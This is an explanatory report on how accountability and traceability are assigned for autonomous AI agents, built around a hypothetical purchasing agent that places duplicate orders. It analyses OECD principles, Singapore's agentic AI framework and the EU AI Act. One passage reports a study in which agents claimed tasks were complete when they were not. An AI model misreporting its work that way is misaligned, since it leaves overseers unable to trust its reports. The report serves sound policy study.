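# Role-based accountability and traceability for autonomous AI agents

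## What does it mean to hold someone accountable for an AI agent?

Role-based accountability means that when software acts without step-by-step instruction, the people and organisations that build, supply or run it must answer for what it does, each according to their role. This depends on traceability, the ability to reconstruct from records what an AI system did, from which inputs and on whose authority. Both ideas are older than AI agents, but agents make them harder to apply.

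### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out several actions, such as calling software tools or placing orders, without approval for each step. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that publishes AI principles, uses a similar definition. Its paper *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes an agent as a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them partly on its own, using whatever tools its goals require and adjusting as inputs and circumstances change. The OECD generally reserves "agentic AI" for more complex systems, in which several coordinated agents divide up a task and work on it over long periods.

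A chatbot that recommends a printer leaves the purchase to a person. An agent given the same request can compare shops, pick a seller, fill in the form and pay, so nobody has a chance to reject the recommendation before the purchase. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a stream of minor actions whose combined effect can be severe. Reviewing every action takes up the time the agent was supposed to save, but a person who reviews only the totals may notice the pattern after the damage is done.

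### A purchasing agent

A hypothetical company uses an AI agent to buy office supplies, with spending limits of $500 an order and $5,000 a day. An employee asks the agent to keep the third floor in printer toner, and the agent decides when to buy, from whom and at what price. One morning, a merchant's website is slow to confirm a $480 order. The agent mistakes the delay for a failure and keeps retrying until it has placed ten orders, which add up to several years' supply of toner. Each order is under the per-order limit, and the $4,800 total is under the daily limit.

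Seven parties stand around this agent.

| Party | Part in the example | What it can know or change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the AI model on which the agent runs | The model's general error rates, but not this company's orders |
| Agent provider | Built the agent from the model, shopping tools and instructions, and sells it | Whether the limits hold, what the agent records, how to stop it |
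| Deployer | The company, which put the agent to work under its own authority | Whether to use an agent at all, for which purchases and with how much money |
| Accountable owner | The head of purchasing, whom the company has named to answer for this agent | The settings, the order history and the off switch |
| User | The employee who asked for toner | The request and how clear it is |
| Merchant | The shop that accepted ten orders | Its own website, and ten identical orders from one customer |
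| Bank | Holds the company's account and makes the payments | The payments, though usually not the reasons for them |

The company is also the principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The deployer and the principal can be different parties, as when a shopping website runs an agent for its customers.

### Accountability and its neighbours

According to the OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, accountability, responsibility and liability are closely related but different terms, and their meanings vary between cultures and languages. Much confusion about AI agents comes from using them interchangeably.

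Accountability is the duty of an identified party to explain conduct, accept judgement on it and bear the consequences. The political scientist Mark Bovens treats it as a relation between an actor and a "forum", which can question the actor, judge the answers and sometimes impose sanctions. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws four questions from Bovens's definition: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under what circumstances. In the example, the head of purchasing answers to the finance director for the agent's orders whenever the spending looks wrong.

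Moral responsibility, in the sense most relevant here, concerns who deserves blame or praise. On the usual view, a person deserves blame only if she had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what she was doing. Suppose the head of purchasing started her job on the morning of the ten orders. She would still have to explain them to the finance director, though nobody could fairly blame her for them. More generally, Cooper and colleagues point out that people who did not directly cause a harm may still be accountable for it because they hold a certain position, can give an explanation or can afford to pay.

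Liability is the legal duty to bear a loss or penalty. If the agent provider's contract promises to refund duplicate orders whatever their cause, the provider pays for the toner even if it did nothing wrong. The head of purchasing pays nothing but must still explain the duplicate order.

Traceability can also exist without accountability. The agent may keep a complete log of all ten orders while nobody at the company has the job of reading it or responding to it. The reverse also happens, when the company names an owner but she has no records from which to explain what went wrong.

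Oversight means watching a system and being able to intervene. A clerk who can press a stop button oversees the purchasing agent, but did not choose the agent or set its limits and is not accountable for those decisions. Baum and colleagues use the phrase "oversight theatre" for inspections and documents that satisfy a regulator's checklist without changing how the system behaves.

### The responsibility gap

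In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that with some machines there is nobody we can justly hold responsible for harm. His premise is that responsibility requires control. An ordinary machine's operating manual sets out what the machine will do, which passes control, and with it responsibility, from the manufacturer to the operator. If a candle in normal use burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode. Other losses are accidents. A technician who steers a Mars vehicle by radio through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, may lose it in a hole through no fault of his own, and society bears the loss.

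On this argument, learning machines turn more and more harms into accidents of that sort. Matthias imagined a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own parameters since installation. It might even prove mathematically that the average waiting time will approach the best possible, but that proof does not predict how long a particular passenger will wait on a particular day. Better engineering would not remove the problem, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

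Matthias traced how programmers lose control of their machines as programming techniques change. A programmer can read hand-written code and correct it line by line. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights, which its maker can only probe with tests. If the network keeps learning while in use, those tests go out of date. An autonomous agent acts out of its maker's sight, so she may hear of a fault long after it occurs. Society can either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face what he called a responsibility gap, where no person meets the usual conditions for being responsible for a harm.

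*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to current AI agents. Neither an agent's developers nor its users can predict what it will do, even though the users wrote the request. The agent may depart from that request because of simple error, misalignment (a mismatch between its behaviour and what people intended), or prompt injection (instructions that a third party has hidden in text the agent reads). This extension matters because a purchasing agent need not learn on the job. One of Matthias's grounds for unpredictability may then not apply, but the model is still opaque and the environment is still uncontrolled.

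The main reply accepts that such machines are unpredictable but denies that this leaves nobody responsible. *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (Königs, 2022) describes an engineer who releases an autonomous vehicle whose behaviour she cannot predict precisely, without trying to anticipate or reduce the risks. It injures bystanders. She could not have foreseen that particular mistake, but she is plainly responsible because she released the vehicle without reasonable care. Matthias partly conceded this in a footnote, allowing that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising their dangers. In the toner case, a company that connected the agent to its bank account without testing for repeated orders cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody foresaw these ten orders.

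That settles the case of the careless deployer, but not of the careful one who tested the agent, set sensible limits and read the logs, and whose agent caused harm anyway. Königs does not rule out a responsibility gap here, but asks those who believe in one to specify when it arises. Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), goes further and argues that people can be answerable without fault if they caused a harm and had a prior obligation to guard against harms of that type. His example, borrowed from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be callous to act as if the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an answer, even if he can only say that he took every care and it was not enough. This differs from strict liability in law because proof of care clears the driver of blame, whereas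 under strict liability it would not change the outcome.

The philosopher David Shoemaker argues that a person cannot be answerable for a harm she had no opportunity to avoid when it happened. Baum and colleagues reply that she had an earlier opportunity to avoid it by taking precautions. Someone who deploys an AI agent has that opportunity each time she sets its limits or reviews its work.

The reply is persuasive but limited. Kiener defends faultless answerability as an inference to the best explanation and acknowledges that the argument is not conclusive. The reply also provides for an explanation but not compensation, which Baum and colleagues treat as a separate question. A bigger problem for the purchasing agent case is that they consider only a single human principal and set aside institutional principals, such as companies. Applying the argument to a company requires specifying which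 person there holds the obligation, and naming an accountable owner is one way to do that.

### Many hands

In *Accountability in a computerized society*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (1996) described the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a computer system that, when it causes harm, none of them answers for it. Unlike in Matthias's cases, where nobody is at fault, somebody may well be at fault here, but the injured party cannot tell who.

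Cooper and colleagues, who include Nissenbaum, restate the problem at four levels. No single person makes every decision in a company that produces software. Within the company, separate groups of engineers write different parts of a program and borrow others from outside. The finished program depends on other programs, and it runs on hardware that can also fail. Machine learning adds another layer, because a company may build its product on a ready-made model that many people developed without a specific use in mind.

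The toner orders are an example of this. The model developer says that it supplied a general-purpose model. The agent provider blames the merchant's slow website. The merchant received ten valid orders, the bank followed its instructions, and the head of purchasing never placed an order. All of this may be true, but the finance director still has no explanation. People may then blame the agent itself, a habit that Nissenbaum called "the computer as scapegoat" and counted as a separate barrier to accountability. She compared blaming a computer for harm to blaming the bullet for a shooting, because the bullet is a cause but has no intentions.

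Kiener argues that a person's duty to answer for a harm does not shrink when others also contributed to it. In one example, an engineer's software speeds up a car because it mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road, and the car's owner has fitted fuel-saving tyres with poor grip. The car crashes, which neither choice alone would have caused. Kiener holds each person answerable for the whole crash, because responsibility is not divided among contributors. It may still be right to question the larger contributor first. On this view AI produces too many answerable people, whereas Matthias saw too few. This is only a modest improvement for the injured party until someone settles whom to ask first.

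### Duties that follow roles

Role-based accountability is meant to settle in advance who is accountable for what. Each party takes on duties that match its knowledge, decision-making authority and abilities. For example, under the OECD principle, "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active part in an AI system's lifecycle, should manage risks according to "their roles, the context, and their ability to act". The moral idea is familiar from other work. Drivers must guard against collisions, and surgeons against harm during operations, because of their roles.

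Suppose the agent buys a $3,000 conference table despite the intended $500 limit. If the head of purchasing mistakenly set the limit to $5,000, she answers for the purchase and may deserve blame for it. If she entered $500 and the agent ignored it, the provider should answer first, because its job was to enforce the limit. Baum and colleagues make the same distinction between a principal who sets an agent's terms badly and a provider whose system fails to follow good ones. Responsibility for the ten toner orders is harder to assign, because the limits were reasonable and the agent stayed within them. The head of purchasing should explain why she thought the limits were sufficient, and the provider should explain why its agent reorders without checking whether the first order went through.

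All this assumes that the person in the role has real power over the agent. If the company names the head of purchasing as the agent's owner but gives her no access to its settings and no way to stop it, she is responsible for something she can't control, and the company should be held accountable for that arrangement.

It also depends on having records. The mistyped limit and the ignored limit would both appear on a bank statement as a $3,000 payment to a furniture shop. To tell them apart, someone needs to know which limit was in force, who set it and what the software did with it. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, divides accountability into answerability and auditability, so that a duty to justify a decision comes with a means of checking the justification. Records help most with the problem of many hands, where the facts exist but are hard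 to find. Cooper and colleagues call tracing such harms "an addressable technical challenge, not an insurmountable epistemological barrier". Records help less with Matthias's gap, because they can't show control that nobody had. They can still show which precautions the deployer took, which make up most of a careful deployer's answer.

An agent's own report is poor evidence of what it did. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which testers probed working agents for weaknesses and found that some reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed they were not. Keeping more records does not help if there are too many for a person to read. A missing record also does not cancel the duty to answer for what an agent did. In Baum and colleagues' account, people harmed by an agent keep their claim to an answer even when nobody can reconstruct why it acted as it did.

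## What do the OECD AI Principles require, and of whom?

Governments first agreed on role-based accountability for AI in May 2019, when OECD ministers adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It contains five principles for trustworthy AI, usually called the OECD AI Principles, and five recommendations on national policy. Principle 1.5 covers accountability in three short clauses.

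### Who counts as an AI actor

Principle 1.5 places its duties on AI actors, which the OECD explicitly defines to include organisations and individuals that deploy or operate AI. The AI lifecycle covers planning and design, data collection, model building, testing, deployment, operation, monitoring and retirement.

In the toner example, the model developer, the agent provider and the company that deployed the agent are all AI actors. So is the head of purchasing, as an individual, because she operates and monitors the agent. It is less clear whether the employee who asked for toner is one. Typing a request could count as operating the agent, but clause (c) lists "AI system users" separately from AI actors, which suggests that the drafters did not mean to include ordinary users. The merchant and the bank are "stakeholders", a wider class that includes everyone involved in or affected by an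 AI system. Principle 1.5 places no duty on them unless they run AI of their own.

The agent meets the OECD definition of an AI system, which is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, including decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. AI actors are therefore accountable for it.

### Principle 1.5, clause by clause

Clause (a) makes AI actors accountable for the "proper functioning" of their systems and for upholding the other four principles. How much each actor must do depends on its role, the context and the state of the art. Context can raise the standard, so an agent that can spend $5,000 a day requires more care than one that sorts email. The standard also depends on what is technically possible at the time. If agent providers now routinely check whether an order went through before repeating it, a provider that omits the check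 falls short of the standard, even if nobody would have expected the check in 2019.

The OECD does not define proper functioning. The toner agent stayed within both its spending limits, so its provider might argue that it worked as designed. Principle 1.4(a) weakens that defence, because AI systems should also function appropriately under foreseeable misuse and "other adverse conditions", and slow websites are a very common adverse condition in online shopping.

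The OECD's explanation of the principle describes accountability as an expectation that organisations and individuals will ensure their systems work properly and demonstrate this, for example by documenting key decisions or allowing audits where justified. After a bad outcome, they should also act to secure a better one in future. This is close to Bovens's picture of an actor who answers to a forum, but the OECD does not identify the forum. Clause (a) covers who is accountable, for what and, loosely, under what circumstances, but not to whom. The head of purchasing might owe her explanation to the finance director, the merchant, a regulator or a court.

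Under clause (b), AI actors should be able to trace the datasets, processes and decisions of the system's whole lifecycle, so that they can analyse its outputs and respond to inquiries. For the toner agent, the datasets include the model developer's training data. The processes include the routine the provider's software uses to retry a slow page, and the decisions include the head of purchasing's choice of a $5,000 daily limit. An investigator might need all of this to explain the ten orders, and would have to collect it from three parties.

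The clause is ambiguous in a way that matters for agents, because "decisions made during the AI system lifecycle" could mean people's decisions about the system or the system's own decisions while in use. The OECD definition of an AI system treats the system's decisions as outputs, which favours the first reading. But the lifecycle includes operation, and analysing an output requires some record of it. A company that kept its design documents but no history of the agent's orders would therefore fall short of the clause on either reading.

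Under clause (c), AI actors should manage risk systematically, in each phase of the lifecycle and on an ongoing basis, so a company that tests its agent before launch but never checks it again does not comply. They should also follow responsible business conduct and, where appropriate, co-operate with one another, with users and with suppliers of "AI knowledge", which covers data, code, models and know-how. This co-operation partly addresses the problem of many hands. For example, the provider can fix the retry routine, but it may learn of the fault only if the company reports the duplicate orders.

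Only clause (c) mentions an actor's "ability to act". Because of this phrase, the model developer doesn't have to manage risks in purchases it can't see. The phrase also gives companies a reason not to keep the ability to intervene. On a literal reading, a provider that can't stop its customers' agents is required to do less than one that can. The clause doesn't require actors to acquire abilities they lack.

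The clause ends with examples of risks, including harmful bias and risks to safety, security, privacy, labour rights and intellectual property. It does not mention financial loss, but the list is open-ended.

### Oversight, challenge and shutdown

Clause (a) of Principle 1.5 also makes AI actors accountable for the other principles, so some of the most practical duties for an agent are in those principles.

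Under Principle 1.2(b), AI actors should put safeguards in place, "such as capacity for human agency and oversight". These should also address deliberate and accidental misuse, and uses outside the system's intended purpose. Because the principle refers only to "capacity", a company could argue that it complies as long as somebody is able to intervene, even if nobody approves individual orders.

Under Principle 1.3, AI actors should give people adversely affected by an AI system enough information to challenge its output. Where feasible and useful, they should also explain in plain language which inputs, factors or logic led to that output. If the purchasing agent drops a small supplier because it misread a price list, the company should give the supplier enough information to contest the decision. It can do so only if it kept the records described in clause 1.5(b). However, the principle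 does not entitle the supplier to a new decision or identify anyone who must hear the complaint.

Principle 1.4(b) calls for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour". The ten toner orders would qualify. Unlike the provisions on oversight and traceability, this one does not specify who should act. Clause 1.5(a) makes AI actors collectively accountable for it, but the company and the provider may each assume that the other is watching for runaway orders. An off switch is also of limited use against a fast agent, which can place ten orders before anyone reads the first confirmation.

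### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

The OECD Council has revised the Recommendation twice. In November 2023 it changed only the definition of an AI system, clarifying that a system's objectives may be implicit, that its input may come from machines as well as people, and that some systems continue to evolve after deployment. These changes make the definition fit agents better. The toner agent took its misleading input from a website, and nobody had explicitly told it not to buy several years' supply. Systems that evolve after deployment, like Matthias's lift, are also more clearly covered.

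*The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024), written for Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, compares the texts before and after the May 2024 revision. The OECD added a provision on overriding and decommissioning systems and replaced the phrase "human determination" with "human agency and oversight". Most important here, it moved traceability and risk management from Principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety, to Principle 1.5.

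The move changed the emphasis of both duties. Engineers keep a log for safety so that they can find and repair faults. A log kept for accountability must also let people outside the engineering team find out who set a limit and why. The new text on risk management also puts more weight on co-operation between the parties.

Giardini and Fritz match 74 types of regulatory requirement to the OECD principles. After the revision, the share under accountability rose by 8 percent to a total of 32 percent. This increase came from reclassifying the same requirements, but it shows how much existing AI regulation consists of assessing, managing and reporting risk, which the OECD now treats as part of accountability.

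### What a government commits to

Unlike OECD Decisions, Recommendations do not legally bind member countries. The OECD describes a Recommendation as a political commitment that adhering governments are expected to do their best to carry out. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* reports that 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had endorsed the principles at the time of the 2024 update.

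Adhering governments undertake to promote the principles and put them into practice. They should also review their regulatory frameworks, adapt them where appropriate, and work together on technical standards and on comparable measures of progress. The OECD's Digital Policy Committee must report to the Council on their progress by May 2029, five years after the revision, and at least every ten years after that.

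The Recommendation applies less directly to companies. It "calls on" AI actors to apply the principles according to their roles, but companies do not sign anything. Nobody can sue the toner company or its provider for breaching Principle 1.5 itself. An injured party needs a national law, a contract or a regulator's rule that turns the principle into an obligation.

### The text applied to an agent

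The finance director who wants to know what the company should have done about its purchasing agent would find the following.

| Question about the agent | Nearest provision | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Who at the company answers for it? | 1.5(a): AI actors, according to their roles | Job title and seniority |
| What must its log contain? | 1.5(b): datasets, processes and decisions | The individual fields, such as which limit applied and who set it |
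| How long must the company keep the log? | None | The retention period |
| Which orders need a person's approval? | 1.2(b): capacity for human agency and oversight | The amount or type of order |
| Who can stop it, and how quickly? | 1.4(b): means to override, repair or decommission | The person and the time allowed |
| Who pays for the surplus toner? | None | The division of the loss |

Binding laws such as the EU AI Act and voluntary frameworks such as Singapore's fill some of these gaps, which the OECD left on purpose. In *Evolving with innovation*, the OECD argues that each government can adapt non-binding principles to national conditions at a manageable pace, and that a flexible text can keep up with technology better than a prescriptive one.

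The history of the text gives this argument some support. The 2019 principles already applied to whoever deployed or operated an AI system, so they cover the companies that now run agents without needing a new category. A list of log fields drawn up in 2019 would probably have omitted the tools an agent called and the web pages it read. Rules on who bears a loss would have been even harder to agree on, because they depend on contract, consumer and banking law, which differ between countries.

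The principles have also influenced other AI laws and guidance. The OECD reports that the EU AI Act, the Council of Europe's AI convention, the US government's voluntary AI risk framework and guidance from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations each adopt its definition of an AI system, refer to it or depart from it only slightly. This is better evidence of the definition's influence than of the accountability principle's, because a legislature can adopt the definition without requiring anyone to keep a log.

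The argument against flexibility is that it leaves nothing to enforce. Each clause of Principle 1.5 contains qualifications such as "appropriate to the context", which give companies room to dispute their responsibility. The agent provider can argue that its role ended when it supplied working software, and the toner company can argue that it could not change the retry routine. Both positions are arguable under the text, and if both prevailed, neither company would have had to prevent the duplicate orders.

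Osmond and Jego (2026) raise a more technical objection in *Mind the Gap*, which compares eleven legal and policy texts on AI with the documentation of six companies that develop agents. The OECD principles and the G7 principles based on them do not treat agentic AI as a separate category. Osmond and Jego argue that both therefore miss the controls people actually have over an agent: its instructions, its permissions to use other software, the restricted environment it runs in, and the code that keeps it working through a task step by step. In their view, a very capable model that only writes text has no agency, while an older, smaller one that runs in a continuous loop and can alter a database has a great deal.

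This criticism fits the G7 texts better than the OECD's. The G7 singles out "the most advanced" models, so it does focus on the model's capability. The OECD's definition covers whole systems and their influence on the world. An agent's permissions are part of the system, so risk management in every phase of the lifecycle would have to cover them. Osmond and Jego are right, though, that nothing in the OECD text directs a company to examine permissions. A careless deployer could document the model's training data at length, ignore the agent's payment permissions, and still claim to have followed the principle.

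The principles' flexibility is easier to defend in an agreement among governments than in a standard for judging companies, because forty-seven jurisdictions would have struggled to agree on detailed rules. Where a government has adopted the principles but passed no rule of its own, an injured party can only argue about what the company ought to have done.

### The OECD's work on agents in 2026

In February 2026, the OECD addressed agents directly in a working paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, which compares existing definitions of AI agents and agentic AI with the parts of the OECD's own definition of an AI system. According to the trade publication PPC Land, all 18 sources reviewed mentioned objectives and outputs, with outputs usually described as actions. Autonomy was also prevalent. Influence on the environment and adaptiveness were frequent but not universal,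 and only four sources mentioned data or input.

Because input has a low count, record-keeping rules built on these definitions could leave it out. The toner agent's mistake began when it read a page that was slow to confirm an order. A log of only its objectives and actions would show the request for toner and the ten purchases, but not the reason for the last nine.

The paper also sets out four levels of autonomy in action, as PPC Land reports. At the lowest, the system recommends and a person decides whether to act. At the next, it acts only if a person approves. At the third, it acts unless a person stops it, and at the highest it acts with no human involvement. The toner agent would be at the third level if a clerk watched its orders as they went out, and at the fourth if nobody did. The software would be identical in both cases, so the provider alone cannot set the level of autonomy,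 which depends partly on the deployer's staffing decisions.

The OECD generally reserves "agentic AI" for several co-ordinated agents, so the toner agent, which works alone, would be an AI agent but not agentic AI. If lawmakers copied this usage, a rule that applied only to "agentic AI" might not cover the ten toner orders. Osmond and Jego criticise the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, for a similar distinction, because a single system with tools can already act on its own. They warn that narrow definitions of agentic AI can create a safe harbour for simpler agents that carry the same risks.

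The working paper is descriptive and assigns no duties. It lists accountability among the subjects that need further exploration. In its summary of the paper, the OECD suggests that later work could sort systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, domain and scale of impact, and calls for more evidence on real-world use to show where safeguards would work best.

The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published the same month, gives more practical advice. According to the OECD, all its member countries, 17 partner governments and the EU back the guidance. It is voluntary, and the OECD presents its practical examples as options, not as a checklist. Some of them fill blanks in the table above. A company should assign oversight of AI due diligence to senior management and give its board responsibility for responsible conduct in AI more broadly. It should document who does what and tell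 its staff. Companies involved in the AI lifecycle should also have a quick way to disengage or deactivate a system that departs from its intended use.

On traceability, the guidance suggests that companies document data sources, the complete code, the settings needed to reproduce outputs, how people use those outputs, the plan for monitoring the system, and its known limitations. This is much more specific than clause 1.5(b), but it suits a developer better than a deployer. The OECD defines traceability here as recording the origins of the data, processes, code and other elements "in the development of an AI system". The list omits approvals, spending limits and the person who granted the agent its authority. A company could document every item and still be unable to show whether the $500 limit was in force when the agent bought a $3,000 conference table.

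The guidance is more useful for sorting out several companies' involvement in a harm. A company that causes a harm should stop it and repair the damage. One that contributes substantially should end its contribution, remedy its part of the harm and press its business partners to prevent more. A company directly linked to the harm only through a business partner should use its influence on that partner and, if that influence is too weak, try to build more, for instance through contract terms. This partly removes companies' incentive to stay powerless, which clause 1.5(c) leaves in place.

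In one of the OECD's examples, whether a seller contributed to harm depends heavily on whether it could have foreseen that harm. A company sells software for monitoring workers to an employer with a record of unlawful union-busting, and the employer uses it to find and dismiss organisers. The seller has contributed to the harm because the harm was likely and the product lacked safeguards. If a university instead obtains the software for a study and then secretly monitors its own staff, the seller has not contributed, because it had no reason to expect misuse from the customer or the stated purpose. By the same reasoning, a provider that knows its agent repeats orders on slow websites would contribute to the resulting harm if it sold the agent without a fix.

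The guidance fits the toner case imperfectly because it concerns harm to people, society and the environment, and a company that wastes its own money on toner mainly harms itself. The test applies more naturally if the agent was spending a customer's money. Even then, the OECD gives no formula for dividing the loss between two companies that both contributed to it.

The guidance also contains little about agents specifically. Its glossary uses the general definition of an AI system and has no entry for agents. The closest passage warns that two AI systems may be harmless separately but dangerous when they interact without guardrails. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, had lobbied for a stronger text. Its *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* welcomes the application of the OECD's risk-based approach to AI but expresses disappointment that the guidance does not identify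 many of AI's human and environmental risks.

*Artificial intelligence and open finance*, an OECD paper published later in 2026 on AI that works with shared financial data, calls allocating responsibility for agents a central policy challenge as systems become more autonomous. When an agent makes an error, it may be hard to determine whether the developer, the deployer or the user is responsible, and the answer may depend on the country. The paper suggests that clear liability frameworks and ways to obtain redress could help build trust, but it does not propose how to divide responsibility among the three.

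## Which roles and duties do newer frameworks and laws assign?

Singapore and the European Union have each specified some of what the OECD principles leave open. Singapore has written detailed, voluntary guidance specifically for AI agents. The EU has passed a binding law that divides duties between suppliers and users of AI systems, but its strictest rules cover only certain uses, which do not include buying office supplies.

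### Singapore's framework for agents

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), describes it as guidance for companies that build their own agents or buy them. Compliance is voluntary. The current text, version 1.5, dates from May 2026 and was updated in June. It incorporates comments from more than 60 companies. IMDA groups its recommendations into four "dimensions".

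The first is to assess and bound the risks before deployment. A company decides whether a task suits an agent, and then how much the agent may do. Risk is higher when actions are hard to reverse, which increases the damage from an error, or when the agent is free to choose every step, which makes errors more likely. IMDA advises companies not to use an unmodified version of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, in systems that handle financial transactions. It also prefers limits that software enforces to limits written into an agent's instructions. The toner agent's $500 limit follows this advice only if the software blocks larger orders.

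One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company might sort tasks by risk. Dayos, a business software company, uses an agent for its internal IT requests. The agent handles 60 percent of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 percent, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

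The second dimension is to "make humans meaningfully accountable". Companies should allocate responsibilities and require a person's approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions, but it also describes having a person approve only payments above a set amount. If the toner company set that amount at $500, all ten orders would go through without approval. The check on unusual behaviour might still catch them if someone had defined ten identical orders in a morning as unusual.

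IMDA recognises that people who approve an agent's actions all day may stop reading them. It suggests measuring how often they reject or change an action, and how long each decision takes. A clerk who approves every order within two seconds is probably not checking them. If the approval system fails, or no reviewer is available, the software should refuse the action.

The third dimension covers technical controls such as testing, gradual rollout, monitoring and logs. One suggested alert goes off when an agent repeats the same kind of tool call too often within a set time. Such an alert could have stopped the toner agent after a few orders. IMDA has since added a starter kit for testing agents. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that the kit checks the tools an agent used, the data it accessed and the decisions it made.

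The fourth dimension concerns end users. Companies should tell them what an agent can do, which data it can reach, and which person to contact if it malfunctions. Employees who work with agents should also learn how agents commonly fail. IMDA's examples include getting stuck in a loop after an error, as happened with the toner.

The framework therefore covers the toner case quite closely, but the evidence that its advice works is limited. Most of the case studies were supplied by companies writing about their own agents. They mostly describe controls and time saved, and include little about how often a control prevented harm.

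### Duties inside the company

IMDA divides the work inside a company among four groups. Key decision makers, such as board members, executives and department heads, set the goals for agents, decide which uses to permit, limit the agents' access to data, and choose how to manage risk and escalate problems. Product teams design, build, test and monitor the agents, and teach people to use them. Cybersecurity teams set minimum safeguards and regularly run test attacks on the agents to find weaknesses. Users should use agents responsibly, attend training, follow company policy and report faults promptly.

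In the toner case, an executive would answer for the decision to let an agent buy supplies. The product team would answer for not testing the agent on a slow website, but a company that bought its agent may not have a product team. The head of purchasing fits two roles. She is a decision maker because she heads a department and a user because she relies on the agent's orders, but neither role's duties include answering for this particular agent. IMDA offers this division of duties only as an illustration, which each company can adapt.

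In another of the case studies, the accounting and consulting firm PwC Singapore comes closer to naming an accountable owner. It uses three agents to draft parts of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the task is suitable and remains accountable for responsible use and human oversight. A risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds and monitors the application, and users check each draft before anyone relies on it. The owner's duty is tied to the use case, so it would continue if the underlying model were replaced.

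### Linking an agent to someone

A company with hundreds of agents needs to know whose they are. IMDA recommends that the company give each agent a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically, issue and track these identities centrally, and tie each one to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. In the January version, IMDA wrote only that companies might need to tie identities in this way, but in version 1.5 it recommends doing so.

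Two of the three options can still leave the finance director without a person to question. If the toner agent reports to a supervising agent, she learns who is responsible only if the supervising agent's identity can be traced to a human. If the toner agent belongs to the purchasing department, the problem of many hands can recur within the department. IMDA partly addresses this by recommending that people who deal with a company's agent receive the contact details of the humans responsible for it.

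The Singapore government appears to be setting itself a stricter standard. According to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026), its technology agency, GovTech, is developing an internal registry of the agents that public bodies deploy and the officers responsible for them. In November 2026 a member of parliament proposed a national registry that would let outsiders verify an agent's identity and authority. The government supported the proposal's aims but said it would first assess whether the country needed such a registry.

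IMDA also advises that people should not be able to grant an agent more permissions than they have themselves, so a manager who may spend $2,000 cannot authorise an agent to spend $3,000. The agent's authority should be narrow, limited in time and not transferable, and the company should keep a clear record of each delegation. The OECD's due diligence guidance does not include this record-keeping recommendation.

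Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, applies this approach to its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues the agent a digital credential that sets out which employee records it may use and how much it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks any action outside those terms, and a tamper-proof log records every step, including blocked actions.

### Platform providers and system providers

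In January, IMDA's diagram of the companies behind an agent had one box for "agentic AI system providers", which covered both complete products and the platforms on which others build agents. Version 1.5 splits that box into platform providers, which supply the software for building agents, and system providers, or app developers, which use that software to build a particular agent. The agent provider in the toner example is a system provider and may rely on another company's platform.

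The distinction could matter a great deal if, for example, the routine that retries a slow page came with the platform. Retrying is harmless when an agent is reading a web page but expensive when it is placing an order. The platform provider wrote the routine without knowing what agents would use it for, while the system provider knew this agent would buy things but may never have looked at the routine.

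IMDA does not say which of them should have prevented the duplicate orders. Version 1.5 separates the two providers' roles in a diagram but gives neither provider duties of its own, so the law firm Baker McKenzie overstates the change when it says the version differentiates their "roles and responsibilities".

It instead advises deployers to settle in their contracts who must do what, including on security, performance and data protection. It also advises them to ask for disclosures about what the agent can do, and for features such as a separate identity for each agent and logs of the tools it calls. If a supplier refuses, the deployer can find another, build its own agent or give the agent less to do. This advice is sensible for a bank with a legal department, but a small company that accepts a supplier's standard terms will probably have to choose between using the agent as it is and not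 using it.

### Provider and deployer in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024, although many of its rules apply only from later dates. The rules described here cover "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of a product, such as certain machinery or medical devices, that already needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws in Annex I, or if it is for a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring. Companies that break these rules can face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

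A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. If the toner agent were high-risk, the company that built it would be the provider and the toner company would be the deployer. A company that builds an agent for its own use has both sets of duties.

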